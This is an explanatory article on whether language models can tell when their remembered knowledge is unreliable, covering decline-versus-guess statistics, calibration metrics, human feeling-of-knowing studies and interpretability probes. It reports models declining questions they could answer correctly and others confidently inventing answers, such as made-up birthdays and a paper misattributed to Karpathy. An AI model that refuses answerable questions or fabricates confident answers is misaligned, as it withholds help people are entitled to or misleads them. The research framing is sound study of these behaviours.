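# Teaching language models when to distrust their own remembered knowledge

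## Answers from memory and answers from search

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of writing, and it picks up many facts in the process. It can answer a factual question from what it learned in training, or look the answer up if its operator has connected it to a search engine. Its memory is good on much-discussed subjects and poor on obscure ones. Researchers would therefore like a model to recognize when its memory is unreliable, and then to search or admit ignorance. Psychologists who study the same skill in people call it metacognition, and language model researchers have borrowed many of their measures.

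### One question and three ways to handle it

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 short factual questions from Google, includes a question about the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. The answer is 24 June 1896. A model can give a date from memory, search for it, or say it does not know, and any of these can be a mistake.

A model answering from memory can give a precise, fluent and wrong date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Birthdays are hard because nothing else about a person predicts them, so a model can't work out a date that appeared once or never in its training text. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of birthday facts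 appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only its first round of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Search removes most of this trouble when the fact is easy to find. The best model that Haas and colleagues tested without tools got 55% of their questions right, and scores with tools were nearly perfect. But searching wastes time and money if the model already knew the answer, and a model that searches can still be wrong. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gave 15 models the same search engine and 1,884 harder questions, many of which require chaining several facts. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, ran an average of 3.4 searches per question and got 84% right, declined 4% and got about 12% wrong.

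Declining to answer is a mistake when the model could have answered correctly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew the answer to each. The model correctly answered 82% of the questions for which it said it did not know the answer.

### Memory, tools and training

Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Closed-book answering means answering without search, documents or other tools. Researchers use it to measure parametric memory, since a right answer can then come only from the weights or from a lucky guess. To use search as a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software around it passes the request to a search engine and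 adds the results to the model's input. The model then either answers or searches again.

Fine-tuning is further training, after the first large round, on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour that the developers want. Each example shifts the weights a little to make the model more likely to give the reply in the example, which might be "I don't know" to a question it tends to get wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying example replies, a scoring rule rewards some attempts more than others, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The choice of scoring rule matters a great deal. Kalai and colleagues argue that a rule that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" favours guessing.

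### Knowing, judging and acting

A single test score can hide three separate abilities: knowing the fact, judging whether one knows it, and acting on that judgment.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts stored in a model's weights from facts the model can recall when asked. To test storage, the researchers give the model the surrounding source text and check whether it can supply the missing fact. To test recall, they ask for the fact with only enough context to make the question unambiguous. They conclude that recall is the bottleneck, so a model may have Racim's birthday stored in its weights and still fail to produce it. In what follows, a model "knows" a fact if it can state it closed-book.

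To isolate a model's judgment of whether it knows an answer, Park and colleagues ask the factual question in one conversation and "Do you know the answer to the following question?" in a new one, so the model cannot simply defend an answer it has just given. A good result does not necessarily mean that the model drew on its memory, because it might have judged by how hard the question looks.

How often a model declines to answer is partly a matter of habit, and the habit is easy to change. In Epoch AI's run of *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of a thousand questions from Google, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added a short instruction that called the test a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The models' weights were unchanged,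 so they had not learned or forgotten anything.

Models with about the same knowledge can also differ in how often they decline to answer. Cheng and colleagues found that, in closed-book tests, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so o3 answered about 41% incorrectly and GPT-5 about 31%. If the two models do have the same knowledge, declining more often lowered GPT-5's share of correct answers by about one percentage point and its share of wrong answers by about ten.

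The gap persists in newer models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly two times in three instead of declining. Gemini 4 Argon did so only 4% of the time, which could reflect much better judgment or just more caution, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

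### Calibration and discrimination

To tell judgment apart from caution, researchers need the model's confidence on each question as well as its answer. The model may give its confidence as a percentage or as a plain "I know" or "I don't know". Researchers may also compute it from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, as in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026).

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a woman who gets 60% of a general-knowledge test right, and who rates each right answer 90% likely to be correct and each wrong one 80%. She is badly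 calibrated, but her discrimination is perfect because anyone who knew her pattern could use her ratings to tell which answers were right. Someone who scored 60% and gave every answer a 60% rating would be perfectly calibrated, but those ratings couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Poor calibration is often easy to fix. One can relabel the woman's 80% as "wrong" and her 90% as "right", and Park and colleagues note that simple rescaling methods lower calibration error without changing the model. Relabeling can't fix poor discrimination, because a person who always says 60% gives the same number for right and wrong answers.

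Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of the $N$ answers that fall in bin $b$, and the best possible ECE is zero. However, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

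The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities earn the best expected score. Fleming and Lau show that it equals a term that depends only on accuracy, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for sorting right and wrong answers into different confidence levels.

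AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you would win, with ties counting as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

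Type-2 d′ (pronounced "d-prime") does a similar job for yes-or-no judgments. It comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates the ability to detect something from the readiness to say "yes". "Type 2" means that the judgment is about one's own answer and not about the outside world. The hit rate $H$ is the share of right answers for which the model said "I know", and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong answers for which it said the same:

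$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. Park and colleagues read a d′ of 0 as chance, 1 as moderate, and 2.5 or more as close to perfect.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more in a model's confidence scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* treats calibration as more useful in deployment. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC, which measures ranking, because the percentages that models state are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative. Both positions seem right for different uses. A doctor who reads "80%" needs answers with that score to be right about 80% of the time, while a program that only picks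 out the least certain answers for checking can use the ranking alone.

### Two models that are right equally often

Suppose models A and B each get 90 of 100 questions right. Model A outputs "I know" for all 100. Model B outputs "I know" for 83 questions, of which it gets 81 right and 2 wrong, and "I'm not sure" for the other 17, of which it gets 9 right and 8 wrong.

B flagged eight of its ten errors, while A's "I know" gives no information about any particular answer. Yet A scores higher if we count only how often the judgment matches the outcome, with 90 matches to B's 89 (81 + 8).

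AUROC and d′ measure this. When a right answer is paired with a wrong one, A always gives both the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. B gives the right answer higher confidence in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs and ties in another 26%. Ties count half, so B's AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. B's hit rate is 81/90 = 0.9 and its false-alarm rate is 2/10 = 0.2, so its d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12.

ECE and the Brier score are calculated from percentages, so we count A's "I know" as 100%, B's "I know" as 95%, and B's "I'm not sure" as 50%. The middle column of the table shows the result if A lowers its claim to 90% for every answer.

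| | A, saying 100% | A, saying 90% | B, saying 95% or 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.027 |
| Brier score | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Type-2 d′ | 0 | 0 | 2.12 |

A reaches a perfect ECE by changing one number, and so beats B on that measure, but it gets no better at spotting its errors. B still has the better Brier score. If B searched every time it said "I'm not sure" and always found the right answer, it would search 17 times and finish with 98 right. A would have to search for all 100 answers to fix its ten errors. Whether eight corrections are worth seventeen searches depends on the resources a search uses and the harm an error does.

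A's d′ can't be calculated directly because its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both exactly 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. Zero is the sensible value because the two rates are equal, and replacing both with the same figure just below 1 gives a difference of zero. A common correction for counts of zero, which the psychology study *Knowing that you know that you know?* applied to a related measure, adds 0.5 to each of the four counts. Here that would change the rates to 90.5/91 and 10.5/11 and give A a d′ of 0.85, purely because adding 0.5 has a larger effect on the rate for ten errors than on the rate for ninety right answers. B's d′ is also sensitive to the small number of errors, and one more false alarm would lower it from 2.12 to 1.81.

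Gemini 3 Flash comes close to model A. Park and colleagues, who use d′ to judge the results of their own training method, tested it and two other commercial models on trivia questions. It got 93% of the questions right, and its self-reports matched the outcome 91% of the time, the best of the three, but its d′ was the lowest, at 0.68. It reported knowing the answer to 96% of the questions, including, by their figures, about 88% of those it got wrong. Many of its "I don't know" replies were to questions it could answer, partly because a model that is right 93% of the time has few errors to flag. Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-reports matched the outcome only 82% of the time, but its d′ was 0.95, and it reported knowing the answer to about half of the questions it got wrong.

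Training can also greatly improve calibration while barely improving discrimination. When Park and colleagues applied an existing calibration method to Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, its ECE fell from 73% to 2%, but its AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.64.

Comparisons between models need care, even with the better measures. Type-2 d′ assumes that confidence in right and in wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau warn that this is false in practice, so a general readiness to say "I know" can still affect the result. AUROC makes no such assumption, but Katyal and Fleming (2024) note in *The future of metacognition research* that it varies with performance on the underlying task, which matters when one model gets half its questions right and another gets nine in ten. Fleming and Lau favoured meta-d′, which takes task performance into account. Park and colleagues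 rejected it because it works only for questions with two possible answers, and a question about a birth date has hundreds.

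## How people judge whether to trust their own memory

People sometimes fail to recall an answer and still feel sure that they know it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, and they also use the term for any judgment, made before answering, that one could give the right answer. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether the feeling is accurate. In his method, people first try to recall the answers to questions such as "What tiny country lies between France and Spain?" For each answer they can't recall, they predict whether they would recognize it. They then take a multiple-choice test, in which Andorra appears among several wrong answers, and the experimenter compares their choices with their predictions.

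Hart's two experiments had only 22 and 16 participants, and the predictions were fairly accurate in both. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, reviewed the many studies that followed and wrote that the feeling of knowing predicts later memory better than chance but far from perfectly. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, also tested how readily people relearned answers they had failed to recall, so the evidence does not all come from multiple-choice tests.

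Hart thought that the feeling of knowing saves effort. People can stop trying to recall an answer they sense isn't in memory and look it up instead, and they can avoid relearning one they sense is there. A language model with a search engine faces much the same choice between relying on memory and looking something up.

Nelson and Narens (1990) named the two halves of this process monitoring and control. They divide thinking into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which oversees it. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions back down. A student revising for an exam is monitoring when she judges how well she knows each chapter, and exercises control when she picks one to reread. Her monitoring is poor if she thinks she knows a chapter that she doesn't. Her control is poor if she correctly judges that she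 doesn't know a chapter well but still doesn't study it.

### Familiar questions and half-remembered answers

Experiments suggest that people infer whether they know an answer from clues, rather than detecting directly whether it is in memory. The two clues that have received the most attention are how familiar the question seems and how much comes to mind when people try to answer it. Hart had earlier supposed that people have an internal monitor that detects directly whether an answer is in memory. Koriat compares this idea to the directory on a computer disk, which lists the names of the files so that you can check whether a file exists without opening it.

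In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) showed people two-digit arithmetic problems such as 24 × 36, repeating some so often that people gradually memorized some of the answers. Each time, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between recalling the answer and calculating it, which was too little time to retrieve the answer before choosing. Correct recall earned more money, but people who chose to recall had to answer quickly, while those who chose to calculate had much longer. People's choices followed their familiarity with the terms of the question, not their knowledge of the answer. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing is more than the first stage of retrieving the answer.

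Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, changed people's feeling of knowing an answer separately from their ability to recall it. People learned pairs of words and later had to recall the second word when they saw the first. Rating the first words for pleasantness beforehand made those words more familiar, which raised the feeling of knowing without affecting recall. Recall improved when people generated the second word themselves instead of just reading it, but the feeling of knowing didn't change. The two were less clearly separate in a third experiment, with general-knowledge questions, where seeing either the question or the answer after a first attempt at recall strengthened the feeling.

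If people judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the question feels, they should be misled when the question is familiar for reasons unrelated to its answer. For example, someone who has practised 24 + 36 many times should feel ready to recall 24 × 36. People should also underestimate their knowledge when a question uses unfamiliar terms to ask for something they know well.

In Koriat's accessibility model, people judge whether they know an answer by trying to recall it. As they search their memory, fragments come to mind, such as a first letter, a similar name or a related fact. According to Koriat, people can't check directly whether these fragments are right, so they go by how many there are and how easily they come. The more fragments come to mind, the stronger their feeling that they know the answer, even if many of the fragments are wrong.

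To test this he needed to count the fragments, which is hard with ordinary questions, so he used meaningless strings of letters. Thirty students saw forty strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, one at a time for one second each. After each string, they named colours for 18 seconds to keep them from rehearsing, then reported as many of the letters as they wished. Each correct letter earned a point, but to discourage guessing, a single wrong one lost all the points for that string. Finally, they estimated their chance of picking out the string from a list of eight, then tried to do so.

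| Letters reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of recognizing the string | 18% | 21% | 40% | 64% | 88% |
| Strings actually recognized | 12% | 53% | 51% | 70% | 90% |

The estimates rose steadily with the number of letters. To see whether wrong letters contributed, Koriat compared cases with the same number of right letters but different numbers of wrong ones. Wrong letters made people more confident, as the cases with more of them had the higher average estimate in 19 of 20 comparisons. They were also a sign of worse memory, as actual recognition was lower in those cases in 15 of 19 comparisons.

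The estimates were good predictors anyway, because 89% of the letters that people reported were right. When most of what comes to mind is correct, the amount that comes to mind is a reasonable guide to whether one knows the answer. Koriat concludes that an accurate feeling of knowing reflects the quality of memory more than any skill at judging it. People with better memories did make better judgments. He measured the accuracy of the judgments with gamma, a correlation between −1 and 1 that, like AUROC, depends only on how the judgments rank. Gamma averaged 0.67 among the students who recognized the most strings and 0.40 among the rest.

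People had some awareness of their errors. When they reported four letters, their estimates averaged 89% if all four were right and 82% if some were wrong. Speed may explain the difference. In a second experiment, with 24 students and five-letter strings, more accurate reports tended to start sooner. People also gave slightly higher estimates after fast reports than after slow ones (43% against 39%), even when comparing reports of the same number of letters.

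Two trials in the first experiment look like exceptions. In each, a student reported four letters that were all wrong, and the two students' estimates averaged 90%. Both had correctly remembered the string from the trial before. Their memory was good, but they failed at source monitoring, the judgment of where a remembered item came from.

Koriat acknowledges that letter strings are an artificial test, but he found the same pattern with general knowledge. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995), he sorted questions by how often they bring some answer to mind and how often that answer is right. The feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that brought more answers to mind, whether or not people later recognized the right one.

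On this account, the feeling of knowing should mislead most on questions that bring to mind a lot of plausible but wrong material. The standard example is the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, although "Sydney" comes to mind at once. Koriat found an extreme case in the 1970s when he asked people to match pairs of opposites in English with their counterparts in an unrelated language. More confident answers were more likely to be correct on the items that most people got right, but less likely to be correct on the items that most people got wrong. A question that quickly brings up many associations and then no more can also create a false feeling of knowing, while one that brings up clues slowly can make people give up on an answer they know.

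The two explanations fit together reasonably well. Reder and Ritter gave people less than a second to decide, while Koriat's participants made their estimates after they had finished searching their memories. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) proposed that familiarity influences the judgment first. They proposed that the amount of material that comes to mind matters later, but only if the question seemed familiar enough to be worth a search.

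### Choosing what to leave unsaid

People can withhold answers they doubt. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) studied how well this works. They distinguished the quantity of what people remember from its accuracy. A witness who names three of the five people present at an event scores 60% for quantity and 100% for accuracy, because everyone she named was there. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her quantity score stays the same and her accuracy falls to 75%.

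In their model, a person finds the best answer they can, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it if that probability reaches some threshold. The sensible threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose that a right answer wins one shekel, a wrong one loses $k$ shekels, and the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Answering then pays on average when

$$p - k(1-p) \geq 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p \geq \frac{k}{k+1}$$

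With equal stakes the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of ten shekels it is 10/11, or about 91%.

Koriat and Goldsmith tried both penalties on 71 students, who took the same test of 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question and state their confidence in each answer. The second time, they could skip questions, and they won or lost money on their answers. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options.

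The students who wrote their own answers got about 47% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions and the stakes were equal, 76% of the answers they gave were right, but they answered only 38% of all the questions correctly. With the ten-shekel penalty, accuracy rose to 88%. The students who faced this larger penalty happened to know more to begin with, so their extra caution seemed to lose them no right answers. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for that difference and included the students who chose from options, the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 89% and lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 45% to 39%.

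The students remembered nothing new the second time and changed only about 1% of their answers. They improved their accuracy purely by deciding which answers to leave out. Epoch AI's guessing-game instruction, by contrast, pushed language models towards answering nearly everything.

A threshold on confidence predicted 92% of the students' decisions to answer or skip. The estimated threshold averaged 61% with equal stakes and 84% with the larger penalty, so students adjusted to the stakes, but less than the formula recommends. They also relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. Among students who wrote their own answers, the gamma correlation was 0.97 between confidence and the decision to answer, but 0.87 between confidence and being right.

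How many correct answers people lose by being cautious depends on how good their monitoring is. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly over eleven levels from 0% to 100%. If she answers everything, she gets half of the questions right. If she withholds every answer below 50% confidence, her accuracy rises to 75%, and the share of questions she answers correctly falls only to 41%. If she raises her threshold to 90%, her accuracy reaches 95%, but she answers only 17% of the questions correctly, because many of the answers she withholds are probably right. A person whose confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would lose no right answers by withholding, while a person whose confidence had nothing to do with being right would lose many and become no more accurate.

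Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment came close to the last of these cases. Thirty students answered 90 questions. When they were allowed to skip questions, they won one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. A third of the questions were ordinary. Another third were deceptive, such as who composed the "Unfinished Symphony", to which many people confidently answer Mozart or Beethoven instead of Schubert. The rest were so hard that hardly any answer came to mind. Because the ordinary questions were easier than the deceptive ones, Koriat and Goldsmith selected a mix of ordinary and hard questions that matched the deceptive ones in difficulty.

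| Questions | Right, if students had to answer all | Right, if they could skip | Accuracy of the answers they chose to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28% | 22% | 75% |
| Ordinary and hard, mixed | 11% | 9% | 63% |
| Deceptive | 12% | 8% | 21% |

The students knew about as many answers in the mixed set as in the deceptive one, but the option to skip questions raised their accuracy from 11% to 63% on the mixed set and only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive one. They needed 50% to break even. They weren't more reckless on the deceptive questions, where their confidence thresholds for answering were about the same as on the ordinary ones. But their confidence was a much poorer guide to whether they were right, with a gamma correlation of 0.26 on deceptive questions compared with 0.90 on ordinary ones. Telling these students to be more careful would have done little good, because they couldn't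 tell which of their answers were likely to be wrong.

### Memory with the internet in reach

In all these experiments, people could rely only on their own memory. Ferguson, McLean and Risko (2015), in *Answers at your fingertips*, studied the effect of internet access. About 100 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada saw general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, and said whether they knew the answer. Fortune (2015) reported about 5% more "don't know" replies with internet access. It described half of the people as having access, but The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that everyone had it for half of the study.

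In The Journal's account, people with internet access had to look up every answer they said they didn't know, so saying "I don't know" got them the answer, which it didn't do without access. They may have been just as sure of their memories as before but set a higher threshold for relying on them. The University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things* offers an explanation of this kind, that people enjoy confirming an answer or satisfying their curiosity. But in some conditions people with access also reported feeling that they knew less, which suggests a change in monitoring as well. The effect is small, and a count of "don't know" replies can't show whether the extra ones were to questions people would have got wrong.

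Searching online seems to raise people's opinion of their own knowledge. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments in which people looked up explanations online and then judged how well they could explain other things. Those who had searched rated themselves higher. According to Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge*, they did so even on topics unrelated to their searches, so what they had just read can't explain the higher ratings.

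Fisher and colleagues tested other explanations for why searching the internet raised people's ratings of how well they could explain things. The effect remained when they controlled for the time people spent, the content they saw and their freedom to choose what to search for. General overconfidence did not explain it either. To test whether people had misread the question and rated what they could explain with the internet's help, the researchers asked them in one experiment to predict how active their brains would be while they answered, after telling them that more activity meant better explanations. Those who had searched still predicted more activity. The effect appeared even when the search turned up nothing useful. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake information they can access for knowledge in their own heads.

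Eliseev and Marsh (2023) later reproduced this result in four experiments, reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. People who searched for explanations rated their explanatory ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

The Waterloo and Yale findings seem to conflict because the two teams measured different things. Ferguson and colleagues asked people about single facts when they could use the internet instead of memory. Fisher and colleagues asked people, after a search, to rate how well they could explain whole topics. The same person could easily show both effects, declining to name a capital city because it is quicker to check, then overrating how well they understand the weather after an hour of searching.

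*Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) is the best-known paper on the internet and memory, but it has the weakest record. It reported four studies and made two main claims. The first was that hard questions make people think of computers. After a block of difficult trivia questions, people named the colours of words on a screen, and they were slower when the words related to computers, presumably because the meaning distracted them. The second was that people who expect to have access to information later remember less of the information itself and more about where to find it.

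Camerer and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated the colour-naming experiment as one of 21 replications of prominent findings. The difference was in the same direction as in the original but was not statistically significant (p = 0.26 in the first round and 0.45 with both rounds pooled). Sparrow and colleagues had not supplied their materials, which made the experiment hard to copy exactly, and Sparrow pointed out problems with the design after the replication failed. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* describes this dispute and reports another failed attempt. Shaw (2022), in *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*, also found no evidence of the effect.

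These failed replications all tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. None tested the claim that people remember where to find information instead of the information itself, so they are not direct evidence against it.

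## What inside a model signals that it knows an answer

When a language model's weights are public, researchers can record every number the model computes while answering a question. If some of those numbers reliably distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't, software could check them and start a search when needed, before the model writes anything.

### Four places to look

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at each of its layers (usually a few dozen). After the last layer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

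The simplest signal is the probability the model gave the words of its own answer. If that probability was low, the answer may be a guess, but a right answer can also get a low probability when there are several ways to phrase it. Asking the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree in meaning avoids this problem. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and the disagreement alone was a sign that it might not know the date.

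Researchers can also ask the model whether it knows the answer, and use either the percentage it states or the probability it gives to the word "Yes".

The remaining method is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations. They run the model on questions, note which ones it gets right, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. A formula this simple can't compute much, so if it predicts well, the information was probably already in the activations.

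Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested two early versions of these ideas in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). First they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, P(True), with encouraging results on a wide range of tasks. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant source material, so it measured whether the model could answer using its memory and the prompt together.

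Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the signals on the same questions in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave six open models 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese, asked for the word that fitted each one, and tested how well each signal separated the words a model could produce from those it couldn't. All the signals computed from the model beat chance, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.84. P(True) and agreement among twenty sampled answers did better than a probe. The worst signal, no better than chance, was the model's own rating, from 0 to 100, of how confident it was that it would recognize the word. But the probability of "Yes" in reply to much the same question was somewhat informative.

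The better signals take more computation. To measure agreement, the model must generate twenty answers, while P(True) requires one answer and then a second pass to judge it. A probe can run before the model generates any text, which makes it useful for deciding whether to search.

Probes aren't always the best predictors on other tasks either. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tried to predict when three models would make mistakes calling a tool. On ordinary tasks, their probes had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70. A measure of how spread out the model's probabilities were as it wrote the tool call scored 0.72 to 0.80, though the differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

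### Familiar names and missing facts

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, in *Do I Know This Entity?* They first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning that a person can recognize.

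Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the same features made this distinction for all four kinds of name. The main "known" feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the main "unknown" feature responded to *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". Both were most distinct in the middle layers.

The researchers then adjusted these features while the chat version of the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer represent that feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a weaker effect, but it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown,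 a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but smaller in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

They also found part of the mechanism behind this. When Gemma recalls a fact, its early layers combine the name's tokens at its last token, and later layers copy facts associated with the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The "unknown" feature makes those later layers draw less on the name.

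In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing, a method for mapping which features strengthen or weaken which others, to describe a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the features for declining to answer are active by default when someone asks a question. A familiar name activates "known" features, which suppress the ones for declining, and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the default and the model declines to answer.

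This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. The name alone is enough to suppress the default, so the model produces a plausible answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write.

People make a similar mistake. For example, familiar terms led Reder and Ritter's participants to try recalling answers they didn't know. Schwartz and Metcalfe could vary familiarity separately from recall, but Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by how many facts the model got right. Their "known" feature could therefore reflect how often a name appeared in training, how many facts the model can recall about it, or both.

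Timing is another difference between these models and people. The models read from left to right, so the activations at the end of a name can't depend on the words that follow. In "When was the player LeBron James born?", the "known" feature is active before the model has reached "born", so it can't be specific to the birth date. People can judge the whole question, and on Koriat's account they also go by what comes to mind as they search their memory. The studies of known names therefore fit the familiarity part of the human account, but they don't test the part about what comes to mind during the search.

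### A probe for when a model needs a tool

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether a probe could predict a model's failures before the model began its answer. They built 15 kinds of single-step task in three groups: calculations, tasks that depended on knowledge, and tasks that required the model to follow a procedure, such as tracing what a short program would print. Each kind had easy, medium and hard versions. Arithmetic, for example, ranged from 20 + 20 to problems with numbers in the trillions.

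Each model had to attempt every task without tools. A task was labelled as needing a tool if the model failed and as not needing one if it succeeded, so the labels differed from model to model. Across the six models, the average success rate was 69% on easy tasks, 54% on medium ones and 16% on hard ones, including some multi-step tasks.

To build the probe, the researchers ran each model on the prompt once and recorded the activations at the last token, before the model wrote anything. They joined the activations from all layers into one list and fitted a linear classifier to 900 labelled tasks, which took seconds on an ordinary processor. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. With only 90 training tasks, it was still above 0.81 for every model.

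The probe also worked better than asking the model whether it needed a tool. The researchers used different signals to decide when Qwen3-4B should use a tool, and compared the results at about 0.76 tool calls per task. The model got 90.4% of the tasks right with the probe and 87.1% with its own yes-or-no judgment of whether it could manage without tools. By default, the models called tools on many easy tasks, so they don't always act on the signal inside them.

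These high scores are only partly about memory. Five of the 15 kinds of task concern knowledge, and the hard versions of those five use invented people, events and codes that could not have been in any model's training data. It is much easier to distinguish a well-known fact, such as the capital of France, from a fact about a made-up place than to tell which of two real but obscure birthdays the model remembers.

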